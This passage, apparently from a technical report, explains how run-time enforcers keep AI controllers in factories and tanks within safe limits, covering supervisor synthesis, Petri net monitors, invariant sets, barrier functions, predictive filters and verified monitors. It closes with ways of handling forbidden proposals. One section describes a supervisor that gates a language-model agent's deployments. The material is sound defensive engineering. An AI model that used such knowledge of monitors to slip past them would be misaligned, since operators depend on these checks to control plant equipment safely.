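The system has six reachable states. Both jobs may be waiting, job 1 may hold robot A or both robots, job 2 may hold robot B or both robots, or job 1 may hold A while job 2 holds B. In the last state, each job needs the robot the other holds, so nothing further can happen. The state still breaks no safety rule, because no robot serves two jobs.

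If the marker state is the one with both jobs waiting, step 3 removes the deadlock and leaves five states. The permitted set then no longer includes two actions that are harmless in themselves: job 2 seizing B while job 1 holds only A, and job 1 seizing A while job 2 holds only B.

A small change shows why the program has to repeat its steps. Suppose a worker starts job 2 by hand, so the supervisor can't prevent job 2 from seizing B. Step 3 removes the deadlock as before. When the program returns to step 2, it also removes "job 1 holds A", because an uncontrollable event now leads from that state to the deadlock. Job 1 can then never begin. The supervisor is still nonblocking, because job 2 can run and the plant can return to the state with both jobs waiting. An engineer who expects both jobs to run has to define the marker states as those in which both have been completed. The program would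 then report that no supervisor exists, and the engineer could add a command that seizes both robots at once or a gate that keeps the worker out.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, found such a gap in an example where a supervisor sits between a language-model agent and the tools it uses to release software. They computed that the release could be made safe only if the supervisor could still refuse a step after the rollout had begun, because otherwise the software could go live after an incident had frozen all releases. Splitting the rollout into two phases solved the problem.

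Even with the right marker states, nonblocking only means that a way to finish exists. An AI that always gives the robots to job 1 leaves job 2 waiting forever without breaking any rule. Theorists have extended supervisory control to requirements such as "every job eventually gets its turn", but according to Wonham and colleagues, such requirements may not have a most permissive solution.

A stricter supervisor can refuse less often than a maximally permissive one. Gu and Zhu count the cost of refusals when the agent responds to each one with a new call to the language model. Their release agent can run its tests and its security scan in either order. In one illustration, the agent sometimes asks to deploy after the tests but before the scan. If the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%, the cheapest supervisor requires the scan first, although both orders are safe. They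 prove that the difference in cost between the cheapest supervisor and the maximally permissive one can be arbitrarily large. The stricter supervisor permits only actions that the maximally permissive one also permits, so a wrong estimate of the agent's habits can raise the cost but can't make the system unsafe.

### Adding a rule as a monitor place

A Petri net can enforce the cell's rule about the sum without searching the states. The "free space" tokens that machine 1 takes and machine 2 returns sit in an extra place called a monitor place. *Feedback Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants* (Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues, 1996) explains how to compute monitor places.

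Let *a* be the number of parts in machine 1, *b* the number in the buffer and *c* the number of tokens in the monitor place. The engineer requires that

*a* + *b* + *c* = 2

at all times. Since *c* can't be negative, *a* + *b* can't exceed two. To keep the total constant, every event has to change *c* by the opposite of its effect on *a* + *b*:

| Event | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Change in *c* |
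|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 starts | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Machine 1 finishes | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Machine 2 starts | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Machine 2 finishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column determines the arrows between the monitor place and the machines. If the cell is empty at the beginning, the monitor place begins with two tokens. The same method works for a general linear rule *w* · *m* ≤ *k*, where *w* lists the weights of the places in the rule and *m* lists the number of tokens in each. The monitor place then begins with *k* minus the initial value of *w* · *m*, and a transition that changes *w* · *m* by *d* changes the number of tokens in the monitor place by −*d*.

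The method can also expose a rule that the supervisor cannot enforce. Suppose the engineer had written only *b* ≤ 2. Machine 1 raises *b* when it finishes, so that event would have to take a token from the monitor place. When the place is empty, the net blocks the event, but the real machine finishes anyway. The engineer therefore has to find a stricter rule that only controllable events can break, such as *a* + *b* ≤ 2. In the cell, this rule excludes exactly the two states that the synthesis removed, but in a larger net, such a rule may exclude more than necessary.

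The deadlock between the robots needs its own rule, because a monitor place for one requirement does not check whether the plant can still finish. At most one job may hold exactly one robot at any time. A monitor place with a single token enforces this. Each job takes the token when it seizes its first robot and returns it when it seizes the second.

In Ramadge and Wonham's factory, a machine that breaks down discards its part, so a breakdown should return a token in a net for the cell. If the engineer forgets this, every breakdown of machine 1 loses a token, and after two breakdowns machine 1 can never start again. If the machine instead keeps its part and finishes it after the repair, the part still counts, so the breakdown should not return the token.

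Yamalidou and colleagues found that the controller's size grows in proportion to the number of rules, not the number of states. Moody and Antsaklis (2000) note that Giua and colleagues had independently derived the same monitors by a different method. Gu and Zhu use such a monitor to ensure that an agent never makes more deployments than a person has approved. The monitor works for any number of approvals, whereas a finite automaton would need an upper limit set in advance.

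### State explosion

The synthesis procedure is fast relative to the number of joint states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of machines.

The specification can also add states. In the factory where two machines feed a buffer, a third machine takes parts from it, and the three machines have 27 joint states. After Ramadge and Wonham added rules for the buffer and the order of repairs, the computed supervisor had 96 states and 302 transitions, too many for them to draw.

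In *modular synthesis*, the engineer computes one small supervisor for each rule and allows a start only if all of them permit it. For the same factory, Ramadge and Wonham needed four small supervisors: one to prevent overflow, one to prevent taking parts from an empty buffer, and two for the repairs. Together they allow exactly the same actions as the 96-state supervisor. Handling the rules separately can also take much less computation. With two rules of 100 states each and a plant of 1,000 states, the upper bound for checking is around 100,000 steps for each rule, compared with around ten million for the combined rule.

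Supervisors that are each nonblocking on their own can block when combined. Suppose one supervisor lets job 1 start only after job 2 has finished, and another lets job 2 start only after job 1 has finished. Either rule alone allows both jobs to be completed, but under both rules neither job can start. Safety rules can't conflict in this way if the system only has to stay within bounds, but rules about finishing work can. Wonham and colleagues point out that checking for such conflicts across the whole plant can again take exponential effort.

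Some coordination problems can be solved without building the joint automaton. For example, a plant may limit its power use by allowing at most three of its ovens to heat up at once. If the ovens are otherwise independent, Ramadge and Wonham's method can compute the most permissive supervisor in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of ovens. But they also cite a proof that no polynomial-time method exists for the general problem once the machines share even one event. Further restrictions on the shared events can make the problem manageable again.

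*Hierarchical synthesis* gives a higher-level supervisor a simpler model that combines details of the original. The simpler model must preserve any difference that matters at the lower level. Adding missing details to meet this requirement makes the model larger, sometimes larger than the original. According to Wonham and colleagues, researchers handled a benchmark production cell with 100 million states by combining hierarchical levels with local supervisors and coordinators.

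*Symbolic methods* represent a set of states by a formula rather than a list. A common form is the binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about a state that ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Wonham and colleagues compare this with writing the number 123 in three digits instead of making 123 marks. A small diagram can describe billions of states, but some rules require a huge one, and the size can depend heavily on the order of the questions. The largest example in their history, a patient table for an MRI scanner, has more than six billion states.

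The supervisor that runs in the plant can be much smaller than the model used to compute it. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, which stand in for automated vehicles that must not meet. The joint model has 25 states, but the supervisor needs only two: either both animals are in their starting rooms, or one is out and the other must stay where it is. In the two-machine cell, a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2 replaces the ten states. A small supervisor is easier to inspect and fits on a programmable logic controller, even if deriving it took a larger computer. Finding the smallest supervisor is NP-complete and impractical for large systems, but a supervisor with a clear structure is usually more useful to an engineer.

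Although the computation can handle these sizes, Wonham and colleagues counted only a few realistic industrial applications in 2018, including a canal lock in the Dutch city of Tilburg. They attributed the small number to engineers' lack of experience with automata and, more seriously, to a lack of industrial-strength software.

### Learned scheduling on a compressed Petri net

Another way to reduce the number of states is to leave out intermediate ones. *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a learned scheduler. One software agent controls each production line, and the lines compete for machines. A Petri net tracks jobs and free machines.

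The agents work on a basis reachability graph. To build it, an algorithm divides the net's transitions into explicit and implicit ones, with no cycle among the implicit ones. An agent chooses only among explicit transitions. Each choice comes with the smallest set of implicit transitions that must happen first. The graph therefore contains only the states after explicit transitions.

In the main example, four machines, R1 to R4, can each hold one job. A job on line 1 goes to R1, then to R2 or R3, and then to R4. A job on line 2 goes to R4, then to R3, and then to R1. With one job on each line, the full graph has 26 states and the basis graph has 11.

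This helped the agents learn. With five jobs on each line, they finished all the jobs in 11 rounds of decisions and 287 time units, compared with 20 rounds and 323 time units for agents trained on the full graph. He and colleagues then tested the method on 36 benchmark problems with new orders, cancellations and machine failures. It had the shortest average completion time on every one. On the first 20, it beat agents trained on the full graph by 4.5% and four common dispatching rules by 8% to 14%. Once trained, the agents made each decision in less than half a second on an ordinary computer, fast enough for most job dispatching.

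The Petri net limits the agents less strictly than a supervisor would. At each step, a mask gives zero probability to any choice that the net does not currently enable, which prevents the agents from taking steps in the wrong order or using a busy machine. They can still take a step that leads to a deadlock later, because the mask, like the next-state check in the two-machine cell, does not work backwards from bad states.

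Such a deadlock occurs in the example when the job on line 1 is at R3 and the job on line 2 is at R4. Each job then needs the machine that the other occupies, as with the two robots. The synthesis procedure would remove this state and leave 25. It would keep the job on line 2 from entering R4 while the job on line 1 is at R3, and would send the job on line 1 to R2 whenever the job on line 2 occupies R4.

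The basis graph's 11 states do not include the deadlock, because the graph treats line 2's moves to R4 and then R3 as a single choice. This agrees with He and colleagues' observation that compression made deadlocks less frequent, but they do not prove that deadlocks are impossible. In the plant, the job spends 26 time units at R4 between the two moves, and another job may reach R3 during that time. An enforcer that approves each move separately therefore needs the states that the compression omits.

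The agents also choose at the same time, each with its own mask, so two of them can pick the same free machine, since each choice is possible on its own. During training, the simulator rejects such a combination and penalises all the agents. An enforcer in a plant should instead check simultaneous proposals one at a time and update the state after each approval, so that it rejects a second request for the same machine. With a mask built from the synthesised permitted set, the agents could learn without entering the deadlock.

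## Computing the permitted range for continuous set-points

The enforcer only has to allow or block a machine start. A set-point for an inflow, a speed or a temperature can take any value in a range, so the enforcer has to compute which part of that range is currently safe. It can't check every state one by one, because a tank level can take infinitely many values. But as in supervisor synthesis, an action is safe only if it leaves some way to keep the plant within its limits afterwards.

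### Why a limit on each variable is not enough

Most plants have inertia. A furnace keeps heating its load after the burner shuts off, and a large valve may need minutes to close. An action that seems to break no constraint now can therefore still take the system into a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

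Suppose the tank from the earlier example is 80 percent full and its level must not exceed 95 percent. The inflow adds between 0 and 10 percentage points a minute, and the valve can change this rate by at most 3 points from one minute to the next. The inflow was 7 in the last minute, and the outflow may be zero. The AI proposes an inflow of 9.

This request meets each limit on its own. It lies between 0 and 10, it is only 2 more than the last inflow, and the level after one minute would be at most 89. But the valve could then reduce the inflow only to 6 and then to 3, so the level would rise to 95 and then to 98 if nothing flowed out. The table shows the highest level for several choices if the valve then closes as fast as possible.

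| Inflow this minute | Inflow in the following minutes | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 0 | 85 |
| 7 | 4, 1, 0 | 92 |
| 8 | 5, 2, 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 6, 3, 0 | 98 |
| 10 | 7, 4, 1, 0 | 102 |

The permitted range is therefore 4 to 8. The lower end comes from the valve, which cannot go from 7 to less than 4 in one minute, and the upper end comes from the level.

*How constraint-aware models can make industrial operations safe and efficient*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, proposes a "safety wrapper" for plants such as petrochemical works. The wrapper predicts the next state and searches for an alternative if that state is unsafe. If it compared only the next level with the limit, it would accept a set-point of 9. Two minutes later the level would be 95 and still due to rise by at least 3 points, and the search would find no safe alternative.

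Lowering the limit on the level would prevent this, but it would also leave much of the tank's safe capacity unused. With an inflow of 10, the valve lets in another 12 points while it closes, so a single limit for all cases would have to be 83. The tank could then never fill beyond 83, although it can safely reach 95 at an inflow of 3 or less.

### Invariant sets

The enforcer needs a limit on the level and the inflow together. Control engineers obtain such limits from invariant sets, which are sets of states that the plant never has to leave. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A set is forward invariant if a given controller always keeps the plant inside it. It is control invariant if, for every state in the set, at least one input keeps the plant inside. An enforcer for an AI needs a control invariant set, because the input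 the AI will propose isn't known in advance.

Let *x* be the state, *u* the input, *w* a disturbance from the modelled set *W*, and *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) the next state. A set *S* within the limits is invariant despite the disturbances if every *x* in *S* has an available input *u* for which *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *S* whatever the value of *w*. The permitted range is then

*P*(*x*) = {available *u* : *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *S* for every *w* ∈ *W*}.

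The enforcer has to settle on *u* before it knows *w*, so a single input has to work for all disturbances.

For the tank, the state has to include the last inflow as well as the level. Call the level *x* and the last inflow *p*. Even if the valve closes as fast as possible, the tank will still receive

*r*(*p*) = max(*p* − 3, 0) + max(*p* − 6, 0) + max(*p* − 9, 0).

The invariant set consists of the states with *x* + *r*(*p*) ≤ 95, and the AI may choose an inflow *u* if *x* + *u* + *r*(*u*) ≤ 95. With *u* = 8, the sum is 80 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 95. The outflow is the disturbance, and it can only lower the level, so a check that assumes no outflow covers every case.

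A lower limit, such as one that keeps a pump from running dry, would need a similar calculation for the largest possible outflow. But the engineer has to include both limits in one calculation, rather than compute the two sets separately and require both. The only inflow that prevents an overflow might later let the tank run dry, just as two supervisors that are nonblocking on their own can block each other.

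### Reachable sets

One way to find an invariant set is to work backwards from the states that break a limit, as the synthesis procedure does for automata. In discrete time, the engineer begins with the set *S*₀ of all states within the limits and repeats

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = {*x* ∈ *S*ᵢ : some available *u* gives *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *S*ᵢ for every *w* ∈ *W*}

until nothing changes. In the tank, the first round removes the states in which *x* + max(*p* − 3, 0) exceeds 95, and the next two rounds add the other terms of *r*(*p*). The AI's request would lead to a level of 89 with an inflow of 9. This state survives the first round, because 89 + 6 is exactly 95, but not the second. In other plants the rounds may never end, since there are infinitely many states, and stopping early can leave unsafe states in the set.

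Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the best-known method of this kind. It computes the set on a grid of states and can assume the worst possible disturbance at every moment. The result is approximately the largest safe set, so the permitted range is about as wide as the model allows, much as with a maximally permissive supervisor. The enforcer then only has to look up a stored value at each decision.

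Most of the computation happens during preparation. With 100 grid points for each variable, the tank's two variables need 10,000 points, four variables need 100 million, and six need a trillion. Schoellig and colleagues identify this growth as the method's main limit.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the grid with a formula. It is a function *b*(*x*) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The enforcer accepts an input only if

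*b*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) − *b*(*x*) ≥ −*α*(*b*(*x*)),

where *α* is an increasing function that starts at zero and never exceeds its argument. The value of *b* may therefore shrink but can't fall below zero. If there are disturbances, the condition has to hold for the worst of them.

For the tank, *b* = 95 − *x* − *r*(*p*) works, and its value is currently 10. If *α*(*b*) = *b*, the condition only requires that *b* stay non-negative, and the permitted range is again 4 to 8. If *α*(*b*) = *b*/2, *b* may fall by at most half in a minute, and the upper end of the range drops to about 6.3. The inflow then falls earlier as the level nears the limit, which reduces capacity somewhat but leaves a margin.

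The guarantee holds only if at least one available input always satisfies the condition. In the tank, closing the valve as fast as possible always does, because it never reduces *b*. The more obvious choice, *b* = 95 − *x*, fails because, with *α*(*b*) = *b*, the condition would permit an inflow of 9 and then one of 6, after which the level would be 95 and no available inflow would satisfy it.

According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the method's main difficulty is finding a valid function for a nonlinear plant with limited inputs. The function an engineer finds usually covers only part of the largest safe set. However, checking a proposal against the function takes little computation. In continuous time, if the input enters the plant's equations linearly, finding the nearest safe input is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard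 software solves quickly.

### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive filter leaves most of the work until the AI has made a proposal. It then searches for a plan of *T* steps that begins as close as possible to the proposal *u*_AI and ends in a state that is known to be safe:

minimise ‖*u*₀ − *u*_AI‖²

subject to *x*₀ = the current state, *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), all limits at every step, and *x*_T ∈ *S*_f.

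The terminal set *S*_f is a small invariant set in which a simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The proposal *u*_AI is in the permitted range if a plan can begin with exactly that value. For the tank, *S*_f could contain the states with a level of at most 95 and an inflow of at most 3, because the valve can then close in the next minute. The plan 8, 5, 2 ends in this set, but no plan that begins with 9 does.

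Longer plans permit a wider range of set-points. A three-minute plan permits the full range of 4 to 8. With a two-minute plan, the inflow has to be down to 3 in the second minute, so the range shrinks to 4 to 6. If plans can last only one minute, the filter finds none, although the tank is in no danger.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) keeps the previous plan in case the search for a new one fails. If the enforcer has approved 8 and finds no new plan a minute later, it applies the stored 5 and then the stored 2, and then the simple controller takes over. The assessor doesn't need to trust the software that searches for plans, because a few lines of separate code can check that inflows of 8, 5 and 2 never take the level above 95.

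Their filter can also use a model learned from data. Predictions become less certain further ahead, so the filter applies tighter limits to the later steps of the plan. It then guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the plant stays within its limits at all times. This guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of the model's uncertainty. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that minor deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits. It always has a solution and gradually brings the plant back to where the original filter works, although the plant may exceed a limit on the way.

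A filter can also simulate one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for the best plan. This takes less computing, but a cautious backup narrows the range. If the tank's backup lowers the inflow by only 2 points a minute, to avoid pressure surges in the pipes, the highest permitted inflow falls from 8 to 6.75.

Kim and colleagues compare three ways to use such a backup. Model predictive shielding simulates the AI's input for one step and the backup after that. If the AI plans an inflow of 7 now and 4 in the next minute, this method would reject the 7, because 7 followed by the backup's 5, 3 and 1 leads to 96, even though the AI's own plan is safe. Gatekeeper also tries later switches to the backup. It would accept the 7, since 7 and 4 followed by the backup's 2 lead only to 93. Backup barrier functions take the smallest safety margin along the simulated manoeuvre as the value of *b*,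 so the engineer doesn't have to find a formula.

Gatekeeper has to simulate what the AI will do next, which is possible for a trained network with fixed weights. A language-model agent would have to submit its plan along with its request, and the enforcer would have to hold it to that plan.

| Method | Guarantee | Work before operation | Work at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | The plant stays within its limits for all modelled disturbances, with almost the widest possible range | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | Looking up a value |
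| Barrier function | The same, but usually with a narrower range | Finding a valid function | A one-step check or a small optimisation |
| Predictive filter | The same if the terminal set is invariant and the limits allow for the disturbances | A small terminal set and a simple controller | An optimisation or simulation of the whole plan |

### Turning a proof into a run-time monitor

The tank's rule is simple enough to check by hand. For a larger system, an assessor may want a computer-checked proof that covers both the control logic and the physics. Differential dynamic logic is a notation for such proofs. The engineer writes the controller's choices and the plant's differential equations as one program, then uses a tool such as KeYmaera X to prove that every possible run stays safe.

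Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train whose position and speed correspond to the tank's level and inflow. The train is at position *x*, moves at speed *v* and must stop before point *e*. It can accelerate at rate *A* or brake at rate *B*, and its controller decides at least every *T* seconds. It may accelerate only if

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

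The second and third terms add up to the distance the train covers before the next decision, and the last is its braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres a second, with *A* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and *T* = 1, the train could stop within 200 metres, but it may accelerate only if at least about 230 metres remain. The states with *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e* form an invariant set. The proof holds for all positive values of *A*, *B* and *T* and needs no grid, but a person may have to find the invariant set and guide the proof. Feng and colleagues also let the shield permit more actions as measurements reduce the uncertainty about the train.

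A proof about a model applies to the plant only if the model describes the plant well. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a water tank as its main example. Its valve can change the flow instantly, so the only upper limit on the flow is (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, where *m* is the maximum level, *x* the current level and *ε* the longest time between decisions. With a maximum of 95, a level of 80 and one minute between decisions, the limit is 15, so the AI's value of 9 would be permitted. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a tank with a slow valve.

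ModelPlex derives three kinds of monitor from a verified model. The controller monitor tests whether the model allows a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the latest measurement is consistent with the model. If the level was 80, the inflow 8 and the outflow at most 10, the next level must be between 78 and 88. A reading of 90 would mean that the gauge is wrong or that liquid is entering some other way. By then it may be too late to prevent an overflow, so the prediction monitor tests beforehand whether a proposed action would stay safe even if the plant deviated from the model by a stated amount.

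When a monitor's check fails, a verified fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if the deviation is bounded. Otherwise, the fallback is a best effort. The difficult reasoning is done in the theorem prover in advance, so the monitors only insert measurements into a formula. Using the prover also prevents errors that are easy to make by hand, such as checking a condition only at the end of an interval when it must hold throughout.

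Like ModelPlex, the older Simplex design switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex adds a proof that its monitors are correct and uses them to check whether the plant still fits the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to plants whose sensors don't show the whole state. The paper defines a fallback as any controller whose every action would pass the controller monitor. A controller that closes the tank's valve as fast as possible meets this definition.

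*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines these monitors with a learning agent. While the model monitor passes, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that, if the model is accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even during training.

The monitors were tested on a simulated car that follows another car. After 1,000 training steps, the agent with monitors caused no crash from any of 12,848 starting positions, while an ordinary learning agent crashed from 10,644 of them. But the agent with monitors braked so much that it lost the leading car in 12,559 cases. Even after 100,000 steps, it kept a steady distance in only 473 cases, or less than 4%.

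In another test, Fulton and Platzer shifted the car's position at random in 5% of steps, which the model did not allow for. Even so, the agent with monitors crashed from only three to seven starting positions. However, their method, justified speculative control, lets the agent try any action once the model monitor fails, because the model no longer justifies the restriction. This makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. In a plant, a failed model monitor should trigger the fallback, as in ModelPlex, because an unverified action is most dangerous when nobody knows how the plant is behaving.

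### Discrete and continuous choices together

Many production decisions combine a discrete choice with a continuous one, such as which robot takes the next job and how fast it moves. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems*, present a method for learning both together without breaking constraints. The policy network produces a list of numbers that is not yet an action. A projection turns this list into one in two steps:

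1. Some of the numbers become scores for assigning operations to robots. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the assignment with the highest score that respects the robots' capacity and the order of operations.
2. Other numbers describe a robot trajectory. A quadratic program finds the nearest trajectory that respects the robot's physical limits.

Every executed action therefore satisfies the constraints, even if the network is untrained and its numbers are random.

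Wan and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated line where robots assemble gear reducers, with up to 100 products and five robot cells. The aim was to keep a weighted sum of completion time and energy use low. They compared the method with two conventional schedulers, which first fix the robots' speeds at either the fastest or the most energy-efficient setting and then optimise the assignments. With 20 products, three cells and equal weights, the new method scored 10% better than the time-saving scheduler and 15% better than the energy-saving one.

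The abstract reports much larger gains, of 36% and 44%, but these are for a weight of 0.9 on time. Such a large advantage over the time-saving scheduler is odd when time counts most. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the fixed robot speeds, but slower robots can't finish sooner, so that scheduler's assignments may also have been poor. The percentages also refer to a normalised score, not seconds or joules.

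The method has also run in a real factory that makes parts for elevator doors. It completed an order of five workpieces in 132.1 seconds, compared with 178.7 seconds for the factory's own rule-based scheduler, and reduced the robots' energy use from 312.1 to 178.7 kilojoules. The policy had learned from past production logs and did not explore during the trial. This is encouraging, but a single order of five pieces is little evidence of how the method would perform over months of production.

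Wan and colleagues present their method as an improvement on penalties, masking and shielding. Their evidence is good for the comparison with penalties, which lower the agent's reward when it breaks a constraint. On the assembly line, the original learning baselines kept breaking constraints and failed to converge. In a simulated charging station for electric cars, two of these algorithms had violation rates of 25% and 57%, while the new method had no violations.

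Wan and colleagues made the baselines usable on the assembly line by giving each a mask that removes invalid actions. The fastest masked baseline needed 181 training episodes to reach 95% of its final performance, while the new method needed 22. They also trained the same algorithm with a mask and with the projection. The average rewards were close with ten products, at −10.5 for the mask and −9.9 for the projection, but were −67.2 and −31.9 with 100 products.

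These results show faster learning and better schedules, but not greater safety, since a correct mask also excludes every invalid action. The direct comparison used only one algorithm, which was designed for continuous actions and may work poorly with masks. The scheduling agents of He and colleagues did learn well with a mask.

Wan and colleagues argue that shields disturb learning and may lead to short-sighted corrections, but none of their baselines had a shield, so the claim is untested. Their own projection resembles a shield that replaces each proposal with a nearby permitted one. It can also be short-sighted, because it checks the constraints one step at a time. The proof that every action is feasible assumes that a feasible action always exists.

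This assumption can fail for the tank. If an engineer entered only the inflow range, the valve's rate and the limit on the next level, the projection would accept the 9, and two minutes later no feasible inflow would be left. The method then stops making decisions. Waiting is usually harmless on an assembly line, but the tank would keep filling. Entering the invariant set as a constraint prevents this. For the tank, the set amounts to four linear inequalities, which a quadratic program can handle. They require *u*, 2*u* − 3, 3*u* − 9 and 4*u* − 18 each to be at most 95 − *x*. At a level of 80, the third inequality gives the same upper limit of 8 as before.

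Wan and colleagues also write that guaranteed feasibility eliminates the need for safety cages and hardware interlocks while a policy is still being refined. This does not follow, because the guarantee covers only the constraints that somebody has written down. Wan and colleagues leave collision avoidance between several robots to future work, and their constraints do not cover the people whom the cage protects.

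## Choosing what happens to a forbidden proposal

When the AI's proposal falls outside the permitted set, the enforcer still has to send the plant a command, because equipment such as a valve must always be in some position. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance how the enforcer will handle a forbidden proposal. Every option below keeps the plant within bounds if the permitted set is correct, but the options differ in what the AI learns, how long a decision takes and how well an operator can follow it.

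### Five responses to one request

The tank from the previous section is 80 percent full, its last inflow was 7, and the permitted inflow for the next minute is 4 to 8. The AI proposes 9.

*Masking* removes forbidden actions before the AI chooses. Suppose the AI picks a whole number from 0 to 10 and the mask leaves only 4 to 8. The network gives 9 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 7 a probability of 10%. The mask sets the probability of 9 to zero and divides the other two by their sum, so the AI now picks 8 with a probability of 75% and 7 with 25%.

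Handling a forbidden proposal is harder when the AI can pick any value in a range. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) proposes squeezing the full range of commands into the permitted one. Squeezing 0 to 10 into 4 to 8 turns a forbidden 9 into 7.6, but also a permitted 7 into 6.8. The paper's version requires both ranges to have the same centre. Since the centre of 0 to 10 is 5, the AI could use only the part of the permitted range from 4 to 6, and its 9 would become 5.8.

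*Projection* sends the nearest permitted value, which is 8. This stays close to the AI's proposal, but it puts the tank at the edge of its invariant set. If nothing flows out, the level rises to 88, and the only permitted inflow is 5 in the next minute, then 2, then 0. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few forbidden proposals in a row likewise quickly left a very small permitted set. Small rounding errors also caused trouble, because a value just beyond the edge is forbidden. The researchers suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the permitted set.

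Projection can also hide a mistake. If a language model outputs 90 because of a unit error, the valve still receives a plausible 8. For machine starts, there may be no nearest permitted action.

*Replacement* discards the request and sends a prepared action. The tank's fallback closes the valve as fast as possible, so the inflow drops to 4. This is much less than the AI requested and reduces production. But the permitted range in the next minute is then 1 to about 6.7, while projection would have left a single value. The enforcer can also pick a permitted value at random. This gives a learning AI more varied experience, but operators would find the valve's movements hard to explain.

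Under *refusal*, the valve gets no new setting. The AI gets a reason, such as "9 is above the current maximum of 8", and tries again. The inflow stays at 7, which is safe for this minute because it is in the permitted range. By the end of the minute, however, the level may be 87 and the permitted range 4 to 5.5, so the AI has only that minute for all its attempts.

*Handover* takes control away from the AI until a person gives it back, whereas replacement lasts for one decision. A fallback controller lowers the inflow to 4, then 1, then 0, and the level peaks at 85. A person can also take over the valve, but probably not within a minute or without having already been watching the tank. It is safer to let the fallback controller act first and then call the operator.

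| Response | Inflow | Effect on learning | Delay | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 4 to 8, as the AI chooses | The AI wastes no training on forbidden actions | The enforcer checks every action, not just one | Normal commands, with no sign that the AI preferred 9 |
| Projection | 8 | The AI gets much of its experience right at the limit | Little for one value, but an optimisation for several linked ones | A command close to the request |
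| Replacement | 4 | The AI sees the fallback's results very often | Almost none | A sudden but familiar movement |
| Refusal | 7 until an attempt passes | A language model keeps the reason only as long as it is in its context | One more call to the model for each attempt | The request, the reason and the new request |
| Handover | 4, 1, 0 | The AI gains no experience until it regains control | None for a controller, perhaps minutes for a person | A clear change of control |

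An engineer can combine these responses. For example, the system might give a language-model agent three attempts within the minute, use the fallback value if all three fail, and trigger a handover if this happens twice in an hour.

### A common benchmark for masking, projection and replacement

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare masking, projection and replacement on the same tasks. In one task, a learned policy had to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to hold a simulated drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, at one point despite random disturbances. They used five variants of common learning algorithms and trained each combination with ten random seeds. All the methods used the same invariant set, so any difference came from the response to a forbidden action, not from the bound.

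No protected policy ever left the safe set, but the unprotected ones did during training. In 30 test flights after training, three of the five unprotected variants still had violation rates of 94% to 96%. The pendulum task was too easy to reveal differences between the methods, since almost all of them ended with nearly the same score.

On average, replacing a forbidden action with a random permitted one scored best on the drone task, and the enforcer stepped in much less often than with projection. But the ranking varied by algorithm. The table gives the average test-flight scores for two of them, TD3 and PPO. PPO ran in two versions, one that picks actions from a continuous range and one that picks them from a list. Scores closer to zero are better.

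| Algorithm | No enforcer | Masking | Projection | Random replacement | Fallback replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.27 |
| PPO, list | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

Of the protected methods, masking performed best with TD3 and worst with continuous PPO. For PPO, many of the differences are also no larger than the spread between test flights. The result in favour of replacement is therefore weak evidence for any particular plant, especially as neither task resembles production. Krasowski and colleagues' practical advice is probably more useful than the ranking. They found replacement the easiest to build for continuous actions and masking particularly easy for discrete ones. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter.

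Other comparisons are also inconclusive. Krasowski and colleagues cite two. In a study of energy-management systems by Ceusters and colleagues, a fallback outperformed random replacement. In a study of car following by Brosowsky and colleagues, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a more recent assembly-line comparison by Wan and colleagues, projection outperformed masking, but the advantage was clear only on large problems.

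### What the AI learns from a correction

When the enforcer changes an action, a learning AI needs a record of what happened, which can take several forms. Suppose the AI asked for 9, the valve got 4 and the level rose to 84. The training data can attribute this result to 9, with or without a penalty subtracted from the reward. They can instead attribute it to 4, the action actually taken, or include both the penalised 9 and the rewarded 4.

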